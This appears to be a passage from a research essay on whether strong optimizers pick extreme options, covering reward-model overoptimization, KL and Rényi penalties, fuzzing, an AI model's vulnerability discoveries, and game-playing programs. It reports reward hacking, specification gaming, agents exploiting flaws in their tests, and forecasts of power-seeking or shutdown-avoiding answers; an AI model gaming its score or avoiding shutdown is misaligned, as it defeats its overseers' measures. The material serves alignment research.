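"Catastrophic" here means that all the benefit of selection disappears. The agent does no worse than if it picked at random from its base distribution, so if its ordinary plans are harmless on average, its extreme ones are too. Arguing that extreme options are harmful requires a further assumption, for example that errors are larger on harmful options than on harmless ones, or that the measure rewards taking resources away from things it omits.

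Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-N with N from 1 to 65,536. They gave true values a standard deviation of 2 and most kinds of error a standard deviation of 1, which makes the correlation between score and value about 0.89, excellent by ordinary standards. With normal errors, the true value of the chosen option rose across the whole range of N. They tested three moderately heavy-tailed kinds of error, each with two distributions of values. In five of these six combinations, the value rose at first and began to fall between 100 and 1,000 draws. In the sixth, it peaked only near the end of the range. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, selection never helped noticeably.

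### How a KL penalty can miss a rare, enormous score

Heavy tails also undermine a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the score is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that distribution.

Under the Pareto distribution with a = 2, one option in a trillion scores above a million. If a model picks such an option once in 100,000 decisions and otherwise behaves exactly as before, its average score rises by more than 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. If it instead picks an option that scores above a billion once in a million decisions, its average score rises by more than 1,000, with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. Because KL divergence is an average, even a drastic increase in how often the model picks such options adds little to it as long as those picks remain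 rare.

In this example, the average true value of the model's decisions barely changes, because nearly all of them are the same as before. But if the options scoring above a million are dangerous, the penalty would not stop the model from choosing them ten million times as often as before.

Zhang and colleagues show that a different penalty avoids the problem. Rényi divergence of order 2 is

ln Σ q(y)² / p(y)

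where p is the base distribution and q the distribution after training. Squaring q makes large changes in rare options much more expensive. The two policies above have Rényi divergences of about 4.6 and 13.8 nats, so the second is no longer the cheaper one. As the order rises, the Rényi divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest single ratio q(y)/p(y). A quantilizer limits exactly this ratio, which is why heavy-tailed errors don't break its guarantee.

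They tested the idea by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a learned score, made heavy-tailed by raising it to a high power. A stronger model graded the results. As training moved the model away from its starting point, the grades rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but typically rose and then levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

Kwa and colleagues showed that bad policies with a small divergence exist, but training may not find them. They tried to produce one by adding to a learned score a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Training adjusted the KL penalty to hold the divergence near a target. The model first wrote reasonable text with a few more uses of "the" than usual. Later it filled its answers with the word, and its score passed a billion. Limiting the range of the score would have prevented this, but a limit can cause other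 problems. For example, if every loss beyond some size counted the same, an agent that trades shares would have no reason to avoid even larger losses.

### Overoptimization of learned scores

Researchers had seen true quality rise and then fall before anyone worked out the theory for heavy tails. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the effect for reward models, networks that learn from comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then selected answers using the small models' scores and had the large model rate the selected answers.

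The large model's ratings rose at first and then fell, while the small models' scores kept climbing. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. For best-of-n, a simple formula fits the ratings:

true score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. They chose the formula using up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

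If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, the true score peaks at a divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws. It falls back to its starting level at 25 nats, or about 200 billion draws, and beyond that selection gives a worse score than no selection. Larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores. The size of the model that wrote the answers made little difference, and the true scores for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

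Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because with them the true score would always rise along with the proxy. Heavy-tailed errors could explain it, so Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the scores from two openly available reward models. Each model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts from a chat model. The smaller model's scores looked normal, as did the larger one's scores for the chat model's texts, but the larger one's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores make it likely, though not certain, that the errors are light-tailed too.

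If the errors are light-tailed and the true score still falls, the errors are probably not independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues suggest that answers with large errors have features people dislike. They also describe a case where errors are normally distributed with mean zero at every level of true value, but vary more among ordinary options than exceptional ones. In that case, selection eventually stops adding value. Gao and colleagues offered a compatible explanation, that heavy selection favours answers unlike any the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

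Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so their curves might not hold for stronger ones.

### Right and wrong answers in competition

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a simple account of how light-tailed scores can mislead. On problems with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics, best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong one. The top score usually comes from the group with the higher average when N is small, but from the group with more spread-out scores when N is large.

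Suppose both groups have normal scores. Right answers have the higher average, μ_r, but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, σ_w. After n draws, the best scores are roughly

right: μ_r + σ_r √(2 ln n)

wrong: μ_w + σ_w √(2 ln n)

Setting these equal gives the point at which wrong answers catch up:

n* = exp( (μ_r − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_r)²) )

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25 instead, n* is about 3,000, and if they differ by 0.2, it is about 270,000. At a difference of 0.1, n* is about 5 × 10^21, which no practical search would reach. A developer who estimated the difference in standard deviations as 0.1 when it was 0.2 would therefore think any practical search was safe.

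The formula is rough because √(2 ln n) overstates how far the best draw reaches. With exact normal tails, the best wrong answer catches up after about 44, 32,000 and 3.5 million draws of each kind in the first three cases. But accuracy starts to fall before that point, and in Yano and colleagues' simulations it peaked close to n*.

They then tested the account on real answers to problems, mostly in mathematics and programming. The data covered 2,878 pairings of a problem with a model that had attempted it, with 10,000 answers per pairing. Six reward models scored the answers. Right answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, right answers had the higher average but wrong answers' scores varied more, which is the condition under which search helps at first and hurts later.

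The harm from more search is easy to miss in an overall average. As the number of draws rose from 32 to 8,192, one reward model's accuracy over all problems increased from 32.6% to 37.3%, but its accuracy on the problems where overoptimization occurred fell from 15.8% to 3.7%.

Yano and colleagues also designed a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing which answers are right. After at least 32 draws, it fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher average represents right answers. If the other curve is wider, the rule estimates n* and stops the search once it has made that many draws. With the same reward model and a limit of 8,192 draws, the rule raised accuracy on the affected problems from 3.7% to 7.9%, left overall accuracy almost unchanged and used 28% fewer draws. It recovered only part of the loss, and it can fail if wrong answers have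 the higher average score.

When errors are more spread out for some options than for others, search can also do worse than choosing at random, which can't happen in the long run with independent errors. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normally distributed but their spread is greatest at one level of true value, a long enough search ends up choosing options at that level. If the worst options have the least reliable scores, the search ends up choosing those. In one of their simulations, more search did harm even though the score ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

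For extreme solutions, the most important case is one where the measure is less accurate for strange plans. A reviewer may be able to judge a familiar clinic schedule to within a few points but have no idea how to score a plan to rebuild the whole health service. If strange plans are also worse on average, their scores will be lower on average and more spread out. A reviewer who scores only a few plans would then tend to pick a familiar one, while a reviewer who scores many would tend to pick the strange plan they had overrated most.

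### Finding the amount of search at which harm begins

A developer would like to know in advance how many draws are safe, but Gui and colleagues show why ordinary tests of a reward model don't reveal this. Best-of-N depends almost entirely on roughly the top 1/N of scores. With N = 64, about half of the chosen options come from the top 1%, but a test that averages over all answers gives that 1% hardly any weight.

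They also show that if two measures are equally trustworthy except in the top fraction δ of scores, the results of best-of-N with the two measures differ by at most Nδ times the range of true values. If the defect is confined to the top millionth of scores, an agent that makes 1,000 draws loses at most 0.1% of the range. The reasoning is the same as for the np bound on choosing a rare harmful plan, and it supports the claim that a small search is safe from defects in the far tail.

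The bound also means that a small search can't detect those defects. A measure may look perfect in 10,000 tests and fail at a million draws, so testing it on a set of answers can't show that it will be reliable in a larger search. In one simulation, Gui and colleagues used errors that are heavy-tailed but close to normal. In theory, the benefit of search must eventually disappear with such errors, but the chosen options were still improving at 512 draws, the most they tried.

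In real data, Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of them, the top-scoring eighth of answers were right more often than average. The other six were all in code generation. With one reward model, accuracy was highest at two draws and fell 5.9 percentage points by 32. With three others, accuracy was lower from the second draw onwards, and by 32 draws it had dropped by between 7.6 and 17.1 points. The researchers used half of the data to choose a limit on the number of draws and the other half to test it. In the six code generation cases, the limit raised accuracy by about 9 points compared with always making 32 draws. The method needs answers that someone has already marked as right or wrong.

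Extreme value theory can sometimes make predictions beyond the test set, provided the tail keeps its shape. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used it to predict bad behaviour that is too rare to show up in a small test. Each query has some probability of producing the behaviour, and researchers can measure that probability even when it is tiny. Jones and colleagues took the ten queries with the highest probabilities and extrapolated from how those probabilities rise as the number of queries grows.

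Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 10^−6 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance. With ten times as many queries, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the pattern continues, a developer who has never seen the behaviour could forecast an exponent of about −2.7 for the worst query in 10,000, a chance of roughly one in 460, and about −1.8 for the worst in 100,000, or one in 60.

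Jones and colleagues' forecasts were fairly good. Using between 100 and 1,000 queries, they predicted how likely the worst of up to 90,000 queries would be to draw out harmful information. Their method came within a factor of 10 of the truth in 72% of cases. It underestimated the risk in 34%, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the queries. They also gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

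Extrapolating from a smaller sample could help defenders of the objection about typical plans, who would otherwise have to sample about a billion drafts to find a harmful plan that occurs once in a billion. But Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test set contained, and they assumed that later queries would come from the same source as the test queries. That assumption fails when people adapt their requests to a model's weaknesses, or when an agent adapts its plans to raise its score.

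### Searches that head for high scores

The calculations in favour of a safe range assume independent draws, and a directed search can reach much further into the tail. Kwa and colleagues ran one against the larger of their two reward models. The search started from some text and repeatedly changed tokens to raise the score. It found a text that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own answers. The chat model would produce that text with a probability of about 10^−582, so best-of-n would need about 10^582 draws to find it. The directed search took a few hours on a single processor.

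A model that used the text in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats but raise its average score by only about 0.02, much less than best-of-n does at the same divergence. The reward model's tail looked light even this far out.

Zhang and colleagues got a more worrying result from a different reward model. Common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary text, but the scores became heavy-tailed when the researchers trained a model specifically to find high-scoring sequences. Under a KL penalty, the target score kept rising while a separate reward model's rating of the same outputs rose and then fell. Rényi penalties reduced both effects.

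Defenders of the objection can fairly say that a small number of independent draws is safe in most of these experiments, and usually better than one draw. They can also point out, as Jones and colleagues do, that a directed search may find behaviour too rare to occur in normal use. That reply is good when the deployed system simply answers and the directed search is only a test, but it fails when the deployed system revises its plans to get higher scores, or when its training did so. In those cases, a safe number of draws calculated from ordinary samples is a poor guide to what the system will end up doing.

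## What random software testing shows about finding rare cases

Software testers have decades of data on how often a search through a vast space finds something rare. Fuzzing means testing a program by feeding it large numbers of random or mutated inputs and watching for a crash. Even a short file can have more possible contents than any computer could try, and often only a tiny share of them cause a crash. Each attempt uses very little computing time, and a crash is easy to detect. Fuzzing resembles an agent that samples possible plans. The possible inputs are the option space, the fuzzer's way of producing them is the base distribution, and the inputs that cause a crash are the rare harmful options.

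### Random characters

The study that gave fuzzing its name began during a storm, when noise on a telephone line added stray characters to what a computer scientist was typing from home and crashed several standard programs. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) fed streams of random characters to 88 common tools, including text editors and compilers, on several versions of the UNIX operating system. On each system, between 24% and 33% of the tools they tried crashed or hung. On one system that had been through commercial product testing, 12 of the 49 tools still failed.

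Many of the faults were simple. Often a programmer had reserved space for a certain number of characters and never checked whether more arrived. One debugging tool hung if a file ended in the middle of a line, possibly because its programmer thought this was unlikely. People used many of these tools every day but rarely ran into the faults, because they rarely typed anything like random characters.

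How rare a fault is depends on how the inputs are generated. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* describes a common experience in which a tester runs a sophisticated fuzzer millions of times until it seems to have found everything, and the next day a colleague finds many more bugs with a new five-line fuzzer. On this view, twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year. Similarly, if one in a billion of an agent's plans is harmful, that rate depends on how the agent currently generates plans, and it can change when developers retrain the agent or give it a new kind of task.

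Simple faults are still common. In *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020) repeated the basic experiment and made 9 of 74 tools fail on Linux, 15 of 78 on FreeBSD and 12 of 76 on macOS. These failure rates, between 12% and 19%, were somewhat higher than those in similar studies from 1995, 2000 and 2006.

### Credit for partial progress

Purely random testing is slow to find a fault that requires several unlikely conditions at once. In a talk for It Will Never Work in Theory, an event about software research, Marcel Böhme described a program that reads four characters and crashes only if they spell "bad!". The program checks the characters one at a time and stops at the first wrong one. Each character can take 256 values, so a fuzzer that picks all four at random needs 256⁴ attempts on average, or about 4.3 billion.

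Most modern fuzzers use coverage feedback. They record which parts of the program each input reaches, and keep any input that reaches a new part as a starting point for further changes. In Böhme's example, the fuzzer starts with four random characters and changes one at a time. It has a one in four chance of picking the first character and a one in 256 chance of changing it to "b", so it needs 1,024 attempts on average to do both. The program then checks the second character for the first time, so the fuzzer keeps that input.

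The fuzzer now has two inputs and picks between them at random, so finding the "a" takes 2,048 attempts. The last two characters take 3,072 and 4,096, for a total of about 10,000. If the fuzzer concentrates on whichever input reached the rarest part of the program, it needs about 4,000.

| Way of searching | Average number of inputs |
|---|---|
| Pick all four characters at random | 4.3 billion |
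| Change one character at a time and keep progress | 10,000 |
| The same, concentrating on the rarest progress | 4,000 |
| Analyse the program and try one input for each path through it | 3 |

The fuzzers in the middle two rows succeed without any model of what the program does, because they get credit for each correct character. Sun and colleagues' model similarly learned to solve its puzzles once it got credit for each test it passed. If the program compared all four characters at once, the fuzzers would get no credit from coverage feedback until the whole word was right, and the search would again take billions of attempts.

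Analysing the program takes the fewest inputs, but it isn't always the fastest method. Böhme's computer could generate 4 billion random inputs in about 6.3 seconds, so a tool that spends a minute on each input would be slower than random testing here.

### Why each new bug takes more work than the last

Coverage feedback doesn't remove the diminishing returns. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured them by running two popular fuzzers with coverage feedback on almost 300 open-source programs, for more than four years of processor time. They recorded how much of each program's code the fuzzers reached and how many bugs the fuzzers found.

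Böhme and Falk estimated the effect of extra machines by assuming that eight machines would find in one minute what a single machine finds in eight minutes. This let them use long runs on one machine in place of short runs on many. The assumption is optimistic, because real machines lose time sharing what they have found.

With 512 machines instead of one, the time needed to find the same set of known vulnerabilities fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. Finding more vulnerabilities in the same time was much harder, because each additional one might require twice as many machines as the one before.

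Böhme and Falk illustrate this with Google, which ran its fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines. Suppose Google finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, but finds five critical bugs in a month on 2.5 million. Once Google has fixed those five, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find five more in a month.

The chance that random testing finds a fault follows the same formula as the chance that a random search draws at least one harmful plan. Testing n random inputs therefore almost always finds a fault that occurs on much more than one in n inputs, and almost always misses one that is much rarer.

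A hypothetical program has ten faults. One input in 1,000 triggers the first, one in 10,000 triggers the second, and so on down to one in a trillion. On average, 10,000 inputs trigger 1.7 of these faults, a million trigger 3.7 and 100 million trigger 5.7. Triggering each additional fault takes ten times as many inputs as the last. Böhme and Falk got similar curves from simulations in which a few faults were common and many were extremely rare, and they infer that real bugs are distributed in roughly this way.

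The pattern supports the objection to extreme-solution arguments, at least for blind searches. Developers can also use it to test an agent. If they sample a million plans and none is harmful, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million plans from that source are harmful.

But the diminishing returns apply to the number of different faults found. The chance of finding one particular rare fault still grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, as the np limit on harmful plans does.

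A long run without new bugs also doesn't show that none are left. Suppose a program has ten faults that are each triggered by one input in 1,000, and ten more that are each triggered by one in a trillion. After 100,000 inputs, a tester will have found the first ten and will probably see nothing new for billions more. According to Microsoft's analysis, no amount of fuzzing lets a tester predict the total number of bugs, so only short- or medium-term forecasts are possible. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare model behaviour have a similar limit.

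Böhme and Falk ran a small experiment comparing blind fuzzers with fuzzers that used coverage feedback. With the same number of machines, the fuzzers with feedback reached much more code if they shared their discoveries. When they didn't share, running 32 of them in parallel scaled little better than running 32 blind ones. In every case, each new piece of code still required exponentially more machines. Cornelius Aschermann, one of the practitioners whose reactions Böhme and Falk collected, pointed out that better feedback and better ways of changing inputs can make a bug orders of magnitude easier to find.

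### A flaw that fuzzers missed for 16 years

FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, is one of the most thoroughly tested pieces of software in the world. Testers have used programs called fuzzers to feed it millions of random video files. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that an AI model made by their company, Anthropic, had found a flaw in FFmpeg that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed for 16 years.

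The flaw causes a crash only if a certain count within a single video frame is thousands of times higher than in any real video. Changing a few bytes of an ordinary file would almost never produce a count that high. Coverage feedback probably didn't help much either, because a video with a somewhat higher count runs nearly the same code as an ordinary one. The flaw wasn't critical, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

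Mythos Preview didn't have to find the right file by chance. The researchers had the model rate each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and they started with the highest-rated files. In a typical run, the model reads the code, generates hypotheses about possible flaws, and runs the program to test them. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found several other important flaws.

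That is far fewer attempts than the fuzzers made, although each run involved a lot of reading and experimenting. Still, nobody could know beforehand which run would succeed. In a separate search of the operating system OpenBSD, the run that found a 27-year-old bug cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost nearly $20,000.

Carlini and colleagues also compared models given the same number of attempts. They used about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing programme, which also supplied most of the programs in Böhme and Falk's study. Each model had one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data. They graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of what the program does next.

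Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases and level 2 in about 100, with a single crash at level 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets. All three models had the same number of runs, so we can't predict much about what a search will reach from a limit on its runs unless we also know how capable the searcher is.

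Other teams soon reported that their own tools, using different AI models, had found the same FFmpeg flaw. These reports are weaker evidence than a first discovery because the teams already knew there was something to find. However, Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes three attempts with each of two publicly available models. Both models pointed to the right general area, but neither identified the flaw.

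Recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small, cheap models the section of code that contained another of Anthropic's showcase flaws, and all eight spotted it. When he later gave six models a corrected version of that code, only one recognized every time that the flaw was gone. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a security system that combines several models, and later used it to find 21 security issues in FFmpeg.

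It is also unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that after the model's release, the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organizations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search also rose sharply, with Anthropic offering up to $100 million in credits to use its models, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws.

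Epoch AI also describes a much less impressive result on curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. This result is consistent with guided search also having diminishing returns. A new method quickly finds the flaws that are easy for it, including some that were nearly impossible for the old method to find, and the remaining flaws are hard for both.

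An option's rarity under blind sampling is a poor guide to whether a capable agent with bounded search will find it. Blind search finds shallow faults within minutes but hardly ever reaches deep ones. An agent that understands the system can think of a deep fault directly, even if the input that triggers it would never turn up among billions of random ones.

### When a flaw raises the score

Fuzzing shows how often a search finds a fault, which doesn't have to score well to be counted. An agent that finds a harmful plan has no reason to choose it unless the plan scores well, so in this respect fuzzing data overstate the danger.

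In another respect, these testing results understate how easily a search can reach an extreme, because a score can guide it there. Suppose the clinic's managers always schedule appointments of 20 to 40 minutes. A program that copies their habits will never schedule one-minute appointments, however many schedules it draws. But a program that starts with 30-minute appointments, shortens them by a minute at a time, and keeps each change that increases the number of patients will reach one-minute appointments after 29 steps. The weekly total will rise from 200 patients to 6,000. The FFmpeg flaw was hard to find because the fuzzers' feedback didn't guide them towards it, whereas every step towards the extreme in the clinic raises the score.

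Evolutionary algorithms search in a similar way. They start with a population of designs, keep the ones that score best, copy those with random changes, and repeat. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects stories of surprising results from researchers in the field.

In one case, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them by their average speed, hoping they would learn to walk or crawl. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, which moved them quickly enough to score well. In another, researchers used an evolutionary program to repair a faulty sorting program, and tested whether the numbers in its output were in order. The repaired version always returned an empty list, which passed the test because it contained no numbers in the wrong order.

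Neither search understood its task or could have examined more than a tiny part of its option space, but both found extreme solutions because these scored well and were easy to reach by small changes. The collection consists of stories that researchers remembered because they were surprising, so it can't show how often this happens.

Another difference is that testers look for faults on purpose. Fuzzers produce strange inputs because strange inputs break things, and Carlini and colleagues explicitly asked their model to find vulnerabilities. An agent asked to shorten a video has no reason to study the decoder for flaws, so it should come across far fewer than a tester does. Turner and Baker made the same point about value-child. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that can raise its score by exploiting a flaw, as some AI agents have done with their tests, because that agent has much the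 same reason as a tester to look for flaws.

AI developers also have a harder job than software testers, because no tool automatically detects harmful plans, such as a clinic schedule that leaves no time for cleaning. Carlini and colleagues could use a tool that automatically detects memory errors, and when an earlier model reported 112 bugs in the Firefox browser, all of them were real.

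## Whether stronger game-playing programs play less like people

Unlike a fuzzer, which looks for strange inputs on purpose, a chess program chooses moves only to win, so any strangeness in its play comes from choosing by score. The rules define winning exactly, and results give every player an Elo rating. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time. A huge number of human games are also on record. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports that people played more than a billion games of chess online in 2019 alone.

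If better search tends to lead to options far from anything people had in mind, programs should play less like people as they get stronger. Some do, especially in games where players have to cooperate. In chess, though, programs and people mostly become more alike as both improve, at least up to the level of the best humans.

### How a learned policy directs the search

AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, taught itself Go by playing against itself. It combines a network's learned responses with a search for each move. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search then runs many simulations, and in each one it follows the move with the highest value of

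Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result the search has found for the move so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of simulations so far, and c is a constant. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that this rule favours moves with a high P at first and a high Q in the long run. In serious play the program makes the move it has tried most.

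A low P can keep a good move out of the search for a long time. Suppose results run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, c is 1, an untried move counts as 0, and a familiar move has a Q of 0.1 and nearly all the probability. The search first tries a move with a P of 1% after about 260 simulations, and one with a P of 0.01% after about a million. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, so it would never have tried the 0.01% move, however good it was.

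Training can widen the search again. AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the network's probabilities during self-play so that the search might try any move. It then trained the network to match the search's choices, so a move that did well in one search had a higher probability in the next.

The narrowing can still cause mistakes. *Chess AI* (2021) describes testing Leela, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, on a hard puzzle with a forced checkmate. Leela examined 60 million positions without finding the mate. Its network had given the right first move a probability of 7.4% and a tempting alternative 15.8%. The search then devoted 92.5% of its effort to the alternative, which turned a preference of about two to one into more than twelve to one.

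### Move 37 and AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 an earlier program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Its most famous move was the 37th of the second game, which Google estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. But Lee's 78th move in the fourth game had the same estimated chance, and he won that game.

People play moves this unlikely more often than once in 10,000 moves, because a Go position offers so many of them. If 200 legal moves each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, a person will play one of them about twice in 100 moves. Testing whether a program plays differently from people therefore requires comparing a large number of ordinary moves.

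Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict human moves. It predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, compared with 49.0% for the network that had learned from self-play for three days. Yet the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues thought AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

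In the same experiment, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero, which trained for 40 days and became much stronger, predicted 51.3% of the professionals' moves, more than the smaller version did. This is evidence against a steady drift away from human play as programs get stronger, although two versions can't establish a trend.

AlphaGo Zero also played like people at some stages of its training. After three hours it captured stones greedily, as beginners do. It later rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and at 47 hours the one it played most often was a common professional sequence. Later still, it most often played a variation that had been unknown. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) similarly reports that AlphaZero independently discovered common human chess openings and played them often. Neither program was trained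 on human games, so the most likely explanation is that many of the moves people habitually play are good.

### How often engines and people choose the same move

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured the resemblance in chess. They took about 500,000 positions from online games at each of nine levels of skill, and checked how often different programs chose the move that the human had played. Leela learns from self-play. Stockfish, long the leading chess program, relied at the time on a very fast search and scoring rules written by experts. Maia is their own program, which uses a network like Leela's but learns from human games and doesn't search. The table gives each version's result at the skill level where it did best:

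| Program | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Leela, rated 1000 on its own scale | 26.3% |
| Leela, rated 2200 | 37.1% |
| Leela, rated 3200 | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, search depth 1 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, search depth 5 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 41.1% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% |

Leela played more like people as it got stronger. Stockfish showed no clear trend, and its versions at depths 11, 13 and 15 matched people about equally often despite differing considerably in strength. Stockfish also matched stronger players more often. At depth 15, it matched players rated 1900 about five percentage points more often than players rated 1100.

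People facing the same position often choose different moves, so no program could match them close to 100% of the time. It is fairer to compare the 46% match with the best available predictor of human moves, which in 2020 was Maia, at almost 53%. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report 57.1% for a later version, Maia-3, in *Chessformer*. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model that also takes the clock into account and beats Maia-3 by 1.34 points overall, and by 4.92 points when players are nearly out of time.

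Strong programs also don't all differ from human play in the same way. The strongest Leela chose the same move as the strongest Stockfish in 47% of positions, but the same move as Maia, which imitates club players, in 63%.

Results for elite players are consistent with this. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) gave a model the 16 moves that Maia-3 rated most likely in each position, along with Stockfish's evaluation of each. For fast games by players rated above 3000 on the site Lichess, the evaluations raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 60.1% to 66.1%. In a wider test that included slower games, the model's prediction error (based on the probability it gave the actual move) fell by 4% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 12% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 22% for those rated higher. The top group had only 105 players, but 91% of them became easier to predict.

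The stronger the player, the more an engine's calculations help predict their moves. The improvement in prediction was largest where the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical mistake and the player avoided it. But even in the top group, players chose one of the 16 moves Maia-3 rated most likely 99.7% of the time. Carlson mentions a classic finding that masters calculate little more than weaker players and are better mainly at seeing which moves to consider. In the terms used for other agents, masters have a better base distribution.

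### Diplomacy without human data

The evidence is different for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They all give orders to their units at the same time, and each turn often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders. Nobody can make much progress alone, so players have to form temporary alliances. In the no-press version that researchers use most, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

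Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without any human games. They began with a two-player version of Diplomacy, where DORA beat top human players by a wide margin. In one position they show from this version, only two of a player's possible actions would dislodge an important enemy unit. Picking actions at random would find one of these about once in a million tries.

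DORA therefore searched by changing a few neighbouring units' orders in plans that were already good. Doing this during training raised its rating from 927 to 1,023, while trying random actions raised it only to 956, so most of the benefit came from starting with good plans.

In the seven-player game, equally good players would score 14.3% on average. A single copy of SearchBot, a human-based agent, scored 1.1% against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA scored only 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot. Two DORAs from separate training runs also did badly when each played alone against six copies of the other, scoring 3.2% and 7.5%.

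Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each training run settled on its own conventions. An attack may need one unit to move and another to support exactly that move, so it fails if two allies have different habits about who moves and who supports. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) gives the simpler example of a cooperative game with free conversation. Agents that had to learn it entirely by themselves would almost certainly not end up speaking English, and would do poorly with an English-speaking partner.

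In a two-player contest like chess, the best move against a perfect opponent is good against any opponent. But when success depends on what partners expect, there may be many equally stable ways to play, and nothing steers an optimizer trained without human data toward the one people use. DORA, a Diplomacy program trained without human data, chose the same order for a unit as human players only 29.1% of the time.

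### Search that stays close to people

That figure comes from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, who looked for a way to search without drifting so far from human play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that adding a short search to Maia made it 5 to 10 points worse at predicting people's moves. Jacob and colleagues suspected that the search settings were the cause. In AlphaGo Zero's search rule, a larger c gives more weight to the network's probabilities. If the network has learned from human games, a larger c therefore keeps the search closer to human play, much as a KL penalty does in training.

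They ran 50 simulations per move with different values of c and measured how often the result matched human players:

| Setting | Chess, players rated 1900 | Go, professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| c = 10 | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| c = 5 | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| c = 2 | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| c = 1 | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| c = 0.5 | 52.4% | 57.1% |

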